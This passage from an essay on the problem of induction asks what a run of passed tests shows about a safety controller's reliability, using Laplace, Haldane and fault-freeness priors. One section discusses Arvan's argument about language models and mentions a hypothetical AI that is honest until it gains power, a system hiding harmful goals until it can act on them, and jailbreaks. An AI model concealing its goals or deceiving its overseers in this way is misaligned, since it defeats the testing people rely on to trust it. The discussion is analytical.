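The rule can also favour the wrong hypothesis. Before 1911, every sample of mercury that physicists had measured resisted an electric current. These results fitted the generalisation that mercury always has resistance, but they also fitted a stranger one, that mercury has resistance above about 4.2 kelvin and none below. Nobody had projected a predicate like the second, so the rule would have favoured the first. Then Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to that temperature and its resistance vanished. The case shows that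 an odd-looking dividing line can be real, and that people may find it only by testing on the other side. It does not refute Goodman, who wanted to describe which generalisations people may reasonably adopt, because a reasonable generalisation can turn out false.

Entrenchment is least useful for a new kind of object, because people have no history of making predictions about it. Goodman partly dealt with this by letting new predicates inherit entrenchment from broader ones. Suppose that every bag opened so far from a certain stack held marbles of a single colour. Someone who draws one red marble from a new bag in the stack can reasonably expect the rest to be red, although nobody has made a prediction about that bag before. In the same way, the record of earlier controllers could support predictions about a new model, if the earlier ones had behaved in service as they did on the test bench.

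But a new object usually belongs to several broader classes. Suppose engineers replace the controller's program with a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. The device is still a shutdown controller, and most shutdown controllers may have done well in service after passing their tests. It is also a neural network, and the record of neural networks may be short or much worse. Goodman's account does not settle which record the new device should inherit.

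### Natural kinds and natural selection

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), W. V. Quine proposed that projectible predicates are those that apply to things of one kind. Two green emeralds resemble each other more than a green emerald resembles a blue one, even if the green one and the blue one are both grue. Quine thought this also explained Hempel's raven paradox. Ravens form a kind, but non-ravens do not, so he saw no reason to count a green leaf as evidence about ravens.

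Quine could not define "kind" without relying on similarity, or similarity without relying on kinds. He concluded that people are born with a sense of which things are similar, and he explained its success by natural selection, since creatures whose sense of similarity leads them to bad predictions tend to die before they reproduce. He added that scientists improve on this inborn sense, as zoologists did when they stopped classing whales as fish.

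This is a plausible account of why people find green natural. It gives much less support to a safety record, because natural selection could not have shaped anyone's sense of which pressure signals are alike. A simulated pressure rise and a real one may look identical on a screen but differ in the electrical noise that reaches the controller.

The appeal to evolution has a deeper problem, which Ebtekar and colleagues make precise with a toy model. Each day, creatures receive a number from 0 to 18 and respond with a number from the same range. A creature survives the day only if it returns the number it received. On the first three days the numbers are 4, 8 and 11, so every survivor has responded correctly to all three. Whether the survivors do better than chance on the fourth day depends entirely on the original population. If every possible way of matching responses to numbers was equally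 common at the start, the survivors' responses to a new number are spread evenly over all 19 possibilities, and only one creature in 19 survives.

### Counting the functions that fit

The toy model is a case of a "no free lunch" theorem, one of a family of results showing that no learning method does better than chance on average over all possible problems. Ebtekar and colleagues prove their version by counting functions, where a function assigns an output to every input. With n inputs and k possible outputs, there are k^n functions. If people have observed the outputs for m of the inputs, k^(n−m) functions still fit. For any untried input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions give each possible output, so each prediction agrees with a fraction 1/k of them.

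If the inputs are the controller's 1,001 occasions and the outputs are "safe" and "unsafe", giving every function equal weight produces the system Carnap rejected.

With 19 inputs and 19 outputs, the three observations in the toy model leave 19^16 functions, or about 288 quintillion. The obvious one is f(x) = x. Another is

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

where the numbers start again from 0 after 18, like the hours on a clock face. The added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so this function fits the observations perfectly, but it gives 9 for an input of 0.

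Statisticians often guard against contrived functions by choosing in advance from a small class of candidates, because a small class is less likely to contain one that fits by luck. The straight lines in this example form a class of 361 functions. But an equally small class contains the contrived function, and the theory gives no reason to prefer the straight lines. Still, a program could choose f(x) = x after the first observation and predict the other two correctly, whereas nobody has a practical way to pick out the contrived function before seeing all three.

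Ebtekar and colleagues show that the past success of simple functions can't by itself justify preferring them, because the same counting argument applies to that record. If we treat each past problem as one observation and the function that solved it as the output, the record fits equal numbers of hypotheses for every possible solution to the next problem. It can't single out a method unless people already favour some continuations of the record over others, so using it to justify induction is circular, as Hume argued.

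### Simplicity and program length

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way of favouring some hypotheses before any evidence arrives. He treated every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data and gave shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each additional bit of length. Predictions then follow by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the shortest program for "always safe" is 100 bits long. A program for "safe up to case 5,000 and unsafe afterwards" also has to store the number 5,000 and an instruction to switch. If this takes another 20 bits, the program starts with about a millionth of the weight of "always safe". The 1,000 passes fit both programs, so they don't change this ratio, and the second program's low probability comes entirely from the initial weights.

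Solomonoff's method can assign a probability close to one that a long run of identical results will continue, because no short program can specify exactly when an arbitrary change will occur. Ebtekar and colleagues show that this depends on how people set up the problem. If the predictor treats all cases as one series, the probability of a change in the next case approaches zero as the run gets longer. But if it treats the run as background information and starts a new series, the probability of a different result stays above some fixed positive value, however long the run was. An engineer who moves a controller from the test bench to the plant must therefore decide whether its working life continues the test series or begins a new one.

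No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, because no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually produce an output. A more basic difficulty is that program length depends on the programming language, so Goodman's problem with green and grue arises again in the choice of language. In a language with a single instruction for "safe until later" and none for "safe", the ranking could be reversed. Adding a translator converts a program from one language to another, so for any two languages the lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but some pairs of languages make that number as large as one likes. For a sequence of any given length, some language makes the method assign almost any probabilities one chooses.

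Scorzato, who claims to have solved the riddle, illustrates the difficulty with a trick. A physicist can combine all the hypotheses of a theory into one new symbol, Ξ, defined so that the whole theory becomes "Ξ = 0", which is as short as a theory can be. His solution is to require that a theory also list the quantities that people can measure directly. The possible values from a single direct measurement must form one unbroken range, or a single convex region if the instrument measures several quantities together. A thermometer reading can be 20 degrees, plus or minus one, but not "either 20 or 30 degrees, plus or minus one".

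Suppose someone measures the colour of a newly found emerald within a second of t, with a clock that is accurate only to a second. On a plot of colour against time, the result is one block, representing a green stone at about t. On a plot of grue against time, the block splits in two, because the stone is grue if the measurement came before t and bleen if it came after. An instrument that measured grue directly would therefore be less precise, or the grue theory would have to add new measurable quantities and become longer. Scorzato compares theories by their shortest formulations, but allows only formulations that preserve what people can measure and how precisely. Under this rule, the grue theory is more complex than the green one, whatever language people use.

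This is the most specific reply to Goodman's table, because people can choose their definitions far more freely than they can choose what an instrument measures. But Scorzato says the restriction on measurement is not a solution by itself, since a theory with a long list of arbitrary exceptions could satisfy it, and he relies on the complexity comparison to exclude such theories. He also aims only to describe which theories scientists accept. He regards whether those theories will keep succeeding as Hume's old problem, which he does not expect anyone to solve. The restriction also does not exclude the hypothesis that a controller is safe only when the pressure rises slowly, because that hypothesis involves only ordinary gauge readings. Only the length of its extra clause counts against it, and that clause is short.

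Ebtekar and colleagues deal with the choice of language by measuring length from an "information vantage point", which includes everything the predictor can already consult, such as existing software, data and programming languages. They prove that no rival can predict a sequence much better than Solomonoff's method does from that vantage point, unless the rival's own code already contains further information about the sequence. Like Reichenbach's defence of his rule, their proof offers a guarantee only relative to the alternatives. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure the predictions will be accurate.

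### Arvan's argument about language models

The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American, used the riddle to argue that nobody can show an AI system to be safe by testing it. His subject was large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers call such a model aligned if its behaviour accords with human values. The argument has four steps:

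1. Researchers have only a finite body of evidence about what a model has learned, whether they watch its answers or examine its internal workings.
2. One function that fits the evidence might be "tell humans the truth". Another is to tell the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie.
3. For every aligned function that fits, infinitely many misaligned ones fit equally well and diverge from it only under some later condition.
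4. Tests therefore cannot reliably show that a model is aligned.

Arvan's date has passed without any such event, but anyone can substitute a later one. He adds that no safety test has examined how a model behaves when it really has power over humanity, because no model has had such power. He also draws the stronger conclusion that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers collect.

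The third step is roughly right. Strictly, a network with finitely many adjustable values, each stored to finite precision, can compute only finitely many functions, but there are far too many to check by testing. The stronger conclusion does not follow from that step, because the number of hypotheses that fit the evidence does not determine how probable they are.

Suppose an engineer gives "always safe" a prior of 50% and divides the other 50% among infinitely many rivals. Under the first rival, the system first becomes unsafe in case 1, under the second in case 2, and so on without end. The engineer cannot give every rival the same positive weight, because the total would exceed 100%, but could give the nth rival a share of 1/(n(n+1)) of the 50%. These shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. After 1,000 passes, the first 1,000 rivals are ruled out, and the rest hold only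 1/1,001 of the rivals' original 50%. The probability of "always safe" has risen to 99.9%, although infinitely many rivals still fit every test.

A more cautious engineer might spread the rivals' 50% evenly over the first million cases. After 1,000 passes, this engineer's probability for "always safe" is still barely above 50%. The first engineer has seen the same tests and considers infinitely many rivals instead of a million, but is far more confident only because the two weight the rivals differently.

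Arvan's count would also apply beyond AI. The hypothesis that gravity will continue has infinitely many rivals in which it stops in 2027, 2028 or some later year, and the hypothesis that a person is honest has infinitely many in which the person stays honest only until a certain date. Arvan proposes that society should control AI as it controls people, with police, armed forces and incentives to behave well. But anyone who expects a model to respond to deterrence tomorrow as it did yesterday is also projecting from a finite record.

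Arvan could reply that gravity is a poor comparison. People have reasons to think that simple laws describe nature, but a language model comes from a complicated training process that nobody fully understands, so people have no right to weight hypotheses about it in the same way. This reply is serious, and it shifts the argument from how many functions there are to which ones training tends to produce.

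Trained models do better than chance on new inputs, which they would not do if training were equally likely to produce any function that fits the examples. Many different settings of a network's adjustable values can produce the same function, so a search through the settings will find some functions far more often than others. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that in large networks, a disproportionate share of the settings compute functions that much smaller networks could also compute. This is a preference for a kind of simplicity, but they leave open whether it extends to all short programs and what it implies for the training methods developers use. The AI researcher Nora Belrose also accepts that networks favour functions that are simple in some sense, but would be "shocked" if this had anything to do with program length.

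So the weights for the functions that training might produce are uncertain, and Arvan is right that developers cannot simply borrow weights from physics. But the same uncertainty undermines his stronger conclusion that the misaligned functions are vastly more probable.

Arvan's better argument, which does not rely on counting, is that a system with harmful goals would do well to hide them until it could act on them. If such a system would reason this way, there is a possible cause for good behaviour that later stops, and so a reason to give that hypothesis more weight. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, provide a more familiar reason. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that most jailbreaks can be seen as breaking a condition that held throughout training. "Safe when people phrase their requests in the usual way" is therefore a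 saferous hypothesis that deserves considerable weight, and testers can check it by phrasing requests in unusual ways. "Safe until 3 March 2031" fits the same record, but it deserves very little weight unless somebody finds a reason why that date would affect the model's behaviour.

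## What an unbroken run of passes is worth in numbers

A rival to "never fails" such as "safe until 2031" fits every pass before that date, so no number of earlier passes counts against it. Statisticians usually leave such rivals out when they put a figure on a test record. They assume that the object has the same probability of failing in every case, during the tests and afterwards, and that one result does not affect the next. Every remaining rival then has a failure rate above zero, so each pass is some evidence against it. Statisticians can then calculate how strongly 1,000 passes support "never fails", although the answer still depends on what they believed about the failure rate beforehand.

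### Laplace's rule of succession

In 1774, Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every possible value of an unknown success probability as equally likely, an assumption statisticians call a uniform prior. For the shutdown controller, this means that before any tests, its chance of handling a demand safely is as likely to lie between 0 and 1% as between 99% and 100%.

We can derive his result without calculus by imagining a computer that picks a random number between 0 and 1 as the controller's hidden success probability. For each test, the computer picks another random number, and the controller passes if the new number is lower than the hidden one.

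1. The controller passes the first n tests only if the hidden number is the largest of the n + 1 numbers picked so far. Each of them is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability is 1/(n + 1).
2. By the same reasoning, the probability of passing the first n + 1 tests is 1/(n + 2).
3. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that the next test is a pass after n passes: (n + 1)/(n + 2).
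4. With m further tests instead of one, the chance that all of them are passes is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

Under the third formula, the rule of succession, the next case has a 99.9% chance of being safe after 1,000 passes. The chance that the next 1,000 cases are all safe is only 50%, and for the next million it is about 0.1%. Under this prior, a technician who relies on the controller once faces little risk, but a manufacturer whose controllers will together face a million demands should expect failures.

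Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. He counted 5,000 years of recorded history, or 1,826,213 days, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) points out that he immediately added that the odds would be incomparably greater for someone who understood what regulates days and seasons. The rule is meant for someone who knows only the count. Augustus De Morgan, a nineteenth-century mathematician quoted at length in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023), therefore called its results minima, which other knowledge could raise. For a controller, other knowledge could also lower them, for instance if an inspector had found a cracked relay.

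The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended a different prior to represent ignorance. It puts more weight than the uniform prior on pass rates near 0 and 1, and it gives (n + ½)/(n + 1) as the chance that the next case passes. After 1,000 passes, the chance of a failure in the next case is about one in 2,000 under Jeffreys's prior, compared with one in 1,000 under the uniform prior. The choice of prior makes much more difference over long runs. The chance of 1,000 further passes is about 71% under Jeffreys's prior and 50% under the uniform prior, and the chance of a million is about 3% and 0.1% respectively.

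Martin and colleagues ask why two priors that are both meant to express ignorance should disagree. Their method uses no prior. It grades each success probability by how compatible it is with the results, then picks the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected error. For runs of up to 30 successes, its estimate generally falls between those of Laplace and Jeffreys. This is reassuring about the next case, although the three methods nearly agree there anyway.

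### Why endless safety has a probability of zero

As m grows without limit, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) shrinks to zero. Under Laplace's prior, the claim that all of infinitely many cases will pass therefore has probability zero, even after a billion passes. Its probability was zero from the start, because the uniform prior spreads its weight over infinitely many possible success probabilities and gives none to the value 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero. Hutter (2009) calls this the zero prior problem in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*.

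The result depends on the number of cases being infinite. If a factory has made 5,000 controllers, and engineers have tested 1,000 of them once each without a failure, Laplace's formula gives a 20% chance that the other 4,000 would all pass.

Carnap ran into the same problem after he abandoned the system in which nobody learns from experience. In 1952 he published a whole family of replacements, which he called the continuum of inductive methods. For a test with two possible results, they give the chance of a pass in the next case as

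(number of passes + a) / (number of tests + a + b)

where a and b are positive numbers chosen in advance. Setting both to 1 gives Laplace's rule, and larger values make people learn more slowly. All these methods allow people to learn from 1,000 passes, and all of them give the universal claim over endless cases a probability of zero.

Carnap did not think this mattered much. He argued that an engineer who calls a law reliable means that it will hold for the bridge she is building, or for all the bridges she will build in her lifetime, not for every bridge in an infinite universe. This is a fair reply for a plant that expects 20 more demands, since after 1,000 passes Laplace's rule gives a 98% probability of passing them all. It does not help a manufacturer that expects a million more, because that number is also finite and the probability is only 0.1%.

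Popper did not count a low probability against a theory. He thought scientists should look for bold claims that are easy to refute, and the more a claim asserts, the less probable it is. That may be good advice for physicists, but the owner of a chemical plant can use a bold claim about the controller only if it is probably true.

*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* describes two solutions to the problem of the claim that an object never fails having a prior probability of zero. People can replace it with the weaker claim that the object almost never fails, or they can give the original claim a prior above zero. Regulators mostly take the first option by setting a limit on the failure rate.

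### The rule of three

An engineer can set such a limit without choosing a prior by asking how high the failure rate could be before an unbroken run of passes would have needed a lot of luck. If the controller fails with probability p in each case, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to look for the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

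For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. At this level of confidence, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out only rates above 3%.

For the controller, 1,000 passes put an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate, or about one failure in 333 cases. Showing that it fails in less than one case in 500 would take about 1,500 passes. If it had failed one test, the upper limit would have been about 4.7/n instead of 3/n.

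The 95% in "95% upper limit" describes the method. If the true failure rate were above 0.3%, fewer than 5% of such test programmes would end without a failure. The 95% is not the probability that this controller's failure rate is below 0.3%, although many people read it that way. Calculating that probability requires a prior. Laplace's uniform prior gives almost exactly 95%, but other priors can give very different values.

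*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding several of the rule's limits together gives a total that is more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests. If ten components have each passed 1,000 separate tests, adding their limits gives an upper limit of 3% on the whole device's failure rate. But for the rate to be that high, every component would have to be near its own limit and have passed its tests by luck. If the ten components are instead tested together 1,000 times, and the device passes only when all of them work, the limit for the whole device is 0.3%.

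### One catastrophe in a billion hours

Civil aviation's target for its most critical equipment is much stricter, at less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. For a failure rate per hour, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. Showing that equipment meets the target would therefore take three billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years of continuous operation for one device or 342 years for 1,000 devices.

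The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems. They also mention a computer for urban trains with a target of one failure in a trillion hours.

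Littlewood and Strigini wanted to know what people may conclude from perfect working. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and first considered an observer who regards every rate as equally likely. If the program has run for T hours without a failure, this observer's probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

T / (T + t)

This is Laplace's formula applied to hours instead of cases. After a failure-free run of any length, the chance of another equally long run is 50%, so an observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours must first see a billion of them, which takes about 114,000 years.

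An observer with more faith in the program can manage with less testing, but nearly all of the resulting confidence then comes from that faith. In one of their examples, the program must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without a failure, and it has run for 1,000. They describe a prior that is just strong enough to meet this requirement. Under this prior, the chance of surviving a million hours was already 46% before the test, and the 1,000 hours raised it by only four percentage points.

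Finding and removing faults does not close the gap either. Littlewood and Strigini applied a statistical model to test data from a command and control system. After each failure, programmers had looked for the fault responsible and tried to fix it, and the model estimated how long the program would then run, on average, before failing again.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean time |
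|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 60 | 12,560 | 393 | 32 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 | 42 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 120 | 56,485 | 896 | 63 |

Between the 40th and the 120th failure, the total test time grew almost ninefold, but the mean time to the next failure only tripled. If that pattern continued, making the program ten times more reliable would take nearly 100 times as much testing. The table covers one program and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini report seeing the same diminishing returns consistently in their work.

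Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so programmers remove them early. The remaining faults rarely show up and add little to the failure rate. In one set of data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the repaired program has to run for a long time again before its behaviour can give confidence in it.

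Littlewood and Strigini claimed that nobody could know such reliability in advance from testing, not that it was impossible. Some products have achieved it, as their records show after very many copies have been in use for years. The guidelines for certifying aircraft software at the time reflected this limit of testing. They set no numerical requirement for software errors and asked for good development practice instead. British guidelines for nuclear plants never allowed assessors to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection also had to have separate safety mechanisms.

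Later writers often cited the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit on what testing can establish, at around one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini denied having set one in their 2011 review of the debate, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible, and faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more demands. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, had needed a failure probability of one in 10 million demands, while the design for a newer reactor required one in a billion.

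The review adds that with very long simulated tests, the main doubt shifts from the number of tests to the equipment that runs them and the program that judges the results. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the judging program cannot detect the failure in question and records a pass every time. A faulty controller then has at least a 1% chance of passing every test, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a sound controller can never exceed 100, even after a trillion simulated demands.

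### Giving "never fails" a prior above zero

Jeffreys had long objected to the zero result. He wrote that the low confidence in further passes under Laplace's rule "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". Following the philosopher C. D. Broad, he and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed in 1921 that a general law should have its own positive prior probability, separate from the probability spread over the other possibilities. The law can then gain support like any other hypothesis.

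According to Wagenmakers and colleagues, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane was the first to turn this idea into a concrete alternative to Laplace's rule, in 1932. In its simplest form, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Give "never fails" a prior of 50%, and spread the other 50% uniformly over all success probabilities, as Laplace did.
2. If the controller never fails, n passes were certain. Otherwise, their probability was 1/(n + 1). The likelihood ratio in favour of "never fails" is therefore n + 1.
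3. The posterior probability of "never fails" is (n + 1)/(n + 2).
4. The chance of a failure in the next case is 1/(n + 2)², because "never fails" must be false and the failure must then occur.

After 1,000 passes, "never fails" has a probability of 99.9%, and the chance of a failure in the next case is about one in a million. The chance that the next million cases are all safe is also 99.9%, compared with the 0.1% that Laplace's rule gave. Even an engineer whose prior for "never fails" was only 1% would give it 91% after the same 1,000 passes.

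Philosophers reached a similar result with a different method. In Carnap's methods, the probability of an outcome depends only on the number of trials and how many of them had that outcome. From the 1960s, Jaakko Hintikka and others let it also depend on how many different kinds of outcome have appeared. Suppose a controller can cut the heating in time, cut it too late or not cut it at all. As long as every test has ended with a timely cut, the claim that every future case will end that way has a positive probability, which grows with each pass. One late cut reduces it to zero. The claim that the controller will always cut the heating, whether in time or late, remains possible and can continue to gain support.

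Solomonoff's method also avoids the zero, because it gives "always safe" a prior above zero.

If "failure rate" means the share of failures in the long run, a system can have a failure rate of zero and still fail. Wagenmakers and colleagues give the example of a series whose exceptions occur at the prime-numbered positions. A controller that fails on demands 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on has a long-run failure rate of zero, because primes become ever rarer, but it never stops failing. Safety engineers avoid this difficulty by assigning a prior probability to fault-freeness, which means that the system has no fault that could ever cause an unsafe failure in its intended use.

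Haldane's figures look too good for a record of 1,000 tests because they assume a uniform prior on the failure rate if the controller can fail. That prior implies an average failure rate of one half. Such a controller would hardly ever pass 1,000 tests, so the passes strongly favor the hypothesis that it never fails. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases would usually go undetected in 1,000 tests, but the uniform prior gives faults that rare almost no weight.

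### The least favourable fault

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, dealt with this by assuming the least favourable form of the rival hypothesis. They argue that experts cannot be expected to state a whole prior for the failure rate of critical software, because they see few such products and seldom learn how reliable those were. An assessor might still defend a single probability P that the program is fault-free, based for example on the developer's record with similar products.

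The remaining probability, 1 − P, belongs to failure rates above zero. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that an assessor can replace any spread of such rates with one particular rate without making the forecast more optimistic. That rate, q, is the one with the same overall chance of producing the n passes. The probability that m further cases are all safe then becomes

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

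The assessor does not know q, so she uses the value that makes this forecast lowest. That value lies between the extremes, where a fault had a good chance of escaping the tests and has a good chance of causing a failure in the next m cases. A program with a very high q would almost certainly have failed in the tests, and one with a very low q will probably get through the next m cases as well.

When the future period is as long as the test series, so that m = n, the minimum has a simple form:

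worst-case probability = 2√P / (1 + √P)

For P = 0.5 this is 0.83, and for P = 0.9 it is 0.97. In the controller's case, with P = 0.5, the least favourable fault causes a failure about once in 1,100 demands and has a 41% chance of staying hidden through all 1,000 tests.

The table compares the forecasts after 1,000 passes. The Haldane column uses a 50% prior for "never fails", and the last two columns are worst cases.

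| Further demands, all safe | Laplace | Haldane | Worst case, P = 0.5 | Worst case, P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 99.97% | 99.996% |
| 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.95% | 83% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 99.91% | 60% | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.90% | 50% | 90% |

The worst-case forecasts fall back towards P as the period grows. Over a million demands, the 1,000 tests add almost nothing to the confidence the assessor had before them. But the forecasts never fall below P, however long the period, and no test programme of practical length could provide such a lower limit on its own. For a system that will face 10,000 demands, a 90% chance of no failures requires either a failure rate of about one in 100,000 or a 90% probability that the system is fault-free. A claim that the system is fault-free also remains valid if some kinds of demand become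 more frequent, as long as no new kinds appear.

Strigini and Povyakalo show that a pessimistic prior can lead to an optimistic forecast. Suppose that two engineers both give fault-freeness a prior of 50%, but the first thinks a faulty controller would fail once in 100 demands and the second thinks once in 10,000. Before any tests, the first engineer puts the chance of getting through 1,000 demands without a failure at 50%, and the second puts it at about 95%. After the controller passes 1,000 tests, the first engineer's estimate for the next 1,000 demands rises to 99.996%, while the second's rises only from 95.2% to 95.5%.

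Passed tests are strong evidence only against faults that the tests would probably have revealed. This is why Haldane's uniform spread produces some of the most confident figures in the table, even though it looks cautious because it assumes that a faulty program fails half the time on average. An assessor who wants a cautious conclusion has to check how the passes change the prior's forecast, because a low initial forecast doesn't guarantee that the conclusion will be cautious.

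Which prior is cautious also depends on the question. If we assume the fault that is least favourable for the next 1,000 demands, the controller has a 71% chance of being fault-free, but this is not a cautious estimate of fault-freeness. If the possible fault causes a failure only once in a million demands, the tests can hardly detect it, and the probability of fault-freeness stays at about 50%.

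A high P is not enough for safety. As Strigini and Povyakalo point out, few people would accept an aircraft whose software had a 90% chance of being fault-free if, in the other 10% of cases, it would cause a failure in one flight out of 100. Failure-free operation helps because it makes such high failure rates very improbable. A modest initial record can justify a modest period of service, which then becomes part of the record for the next period.

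A single failure ends the argument, because the probability that the product is fault-free drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as realistic. When a product that engineers believed had no design faults fails because of one, they normally withdraw and repair it, and the repaired product needs a new assessment.

Even the developer's earlier products may have had faults that cause failures too rarely to have shown up in a long record. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore allow the assessor to replace "never fails" with a tiny failure rate. A rate of one failure in 10 million demands would lower the forecast for the next 1,000 demands by only about one part in 10,000. But the forecast would no longer stay at or above P indefinitely, and over a billion demands a failure would be practically certain.

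### Independence, constancy and exchangeability

All these figures assume that the cases are independent and that the failure probability is constant. Cases are independent if, for someone who already knew the failure rate, the result of one would give no further information about another. If engineers feed the same signal to a fully predictable program 1,000 times, the runs count as only one test. The failure probability is constant if it is the same in service as in the tests, which requires a similar mix of situations and an unchanged object.

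People can reason about a single controller's test results without assuming that it has a fixed but unknown failure probability, which may seem a strange assumption. In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that they can instead regard the results as exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same results is equally probable. With one failure in three tests, for example, the failure is as likely to come first as second or third. De Finetti proved that anyone who regards a potentially endless series this way must assign the same probabilities as someone who believes in a constant unknown failure rate, has a prior for it and treats the cases as independent given the rate.

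The proof applies only to a series that could continue indefinitely. If engineers draw controllers from a batch of 5,000 without putting them back, the results are exchangeable, but each sound controller they remove slightly changes what is left. In 1980, Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed that this effect is negligible when the sample is a small part of the whole. For ten controllers out of 5,000, it changes any probability by at most 0.8 percentage points.

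De Finetti's theorem implies that, under mild conditions, a person who regards cases as exchangeable will come to expect roughly the frequency observed so far. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe this as a solution to Hume's problem, which seems too generous because exchangeability is itself a version of the assumption that Hume questioned. Exchangeability also doesn't guarantee that people learn from experience. Results are exchangeable in the system Carnap rejected, but in de Finetti's terms its user is certain from the start that the failure rate is one half, so no run of passes changes what they expect.

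The theorem does help an engineer see what she assumes when she uses any of these formulas. Suppose that the controller's program counts demands in a ten-bit register, which holds numbers only up to 1,023, and stops responding when the count overflows. The controller will pass all 1,000 tests and then fail on demand 1,024. An engineer who suspects such a fault cannot treat the results as exchangeable, because the position of a case in the series now matters, and the percentages in the table are of no use to her. She can check for the fault by running 24 more tests, provided that nobody has reset the counter.

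## Why some passed tests count for more than others

The engineer would learn more about the suspected counter from those 24 extra tests than from the 1,000 before them, because a controller with that fault cannot pass them all. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill asked why some observations count for more than others. When a chemist examines one sample of a new substance, other chemists accept the result for every sample. Yet people had seen countless black crows and no others, and Mill thought that one reliable witness who reported catching a grey crow in some unexplored region would outweigh them all. He wrote that anyone who could explain why one instance is sometimes enough, and thousands sometimes are not, would have solved the problem of induction.

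### Facts that license an inference

John Norton's answer is that the difference lies in facts about the subject. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compared two inferences of exactly the same form:

- Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do.
- Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do.

Chemistry textbooks rely on inferences like the one about bismuth, often drawn from a few samples. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. Sulphur is an exception, because it takes several forms with different melting points. "Wax" is a name for many different mixtures of hydrocarbons, so one block is weak evidence about the next. Norton calls the fact that supports such an inference its material postulate. He holds that every induction depends on one, even if the person making it is unaware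 of it.

Requiring the samples to be uniform does not save a universal rule, because "uniform" either has to be defined using facts about bismuth and wax or just means "such that the inference works". Norton makes a similar objection to Quine's natural kinds, since scientists use their current theories to find out which kinds are natural.

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton adds the case of radium chloride. Marie Curie needed several tons of ore residue and several thousand crystallisations to obtain a few tenths of a gram of radium. Yet she and Ernest Rutherford generalised from such small samples to the crystal form of all radium chloride. They could do so because chemists already knew which features of a crystal are determined by its substance. One crystal of table salt reveals the arrangement of axes that all salt crystals share, but not the shape of other salt crystals, which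 can grow as cubes or, in the presence of urea, as octahedra. Crystallographers took generations to discover that the arrangement of axes was the property to record.

The controller's parts differ in a similar way. If its program follows fixed rules and always starts from the same state, one pass with a given signal shows how it will always respond to that exact signal. One successful closing of the relay is much weaker evidence that it will close again, because contacts wear and stick. A pass with a slow pressure rise is little evidence of a pass with a fast one unless some fact connects them, for example that the program compares the pressure with the limit and does not use the speed of the rise. An engineer who learns this from the code has made the 1,000 passes more informative without running another test.

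People learn the licensing facts by induction too, so the regress described earlier remains. Norton's account also gives no measure of how much stronger the inference about bismuth is than the one about wax, though he doesn't object to using probabilities for this where the facts justify them.

### Tests that could have gone wrong

Popper thought that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim could easily have failed. He admired Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity would bend starlight by a definite amount, because measurements during the eclipse of 1919 could have refuted it. He contrasted this prediction with the theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler, whose followers seemed able to explain anything a patient did. Popper called a claim "corroborated" if it had survived serious attempts to refute it, but he insisted that this does not make the claim probable. In his view,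 a degree of corroboration measures how well a claim has done in past tests and implies nothing about how well it will do in future ones.

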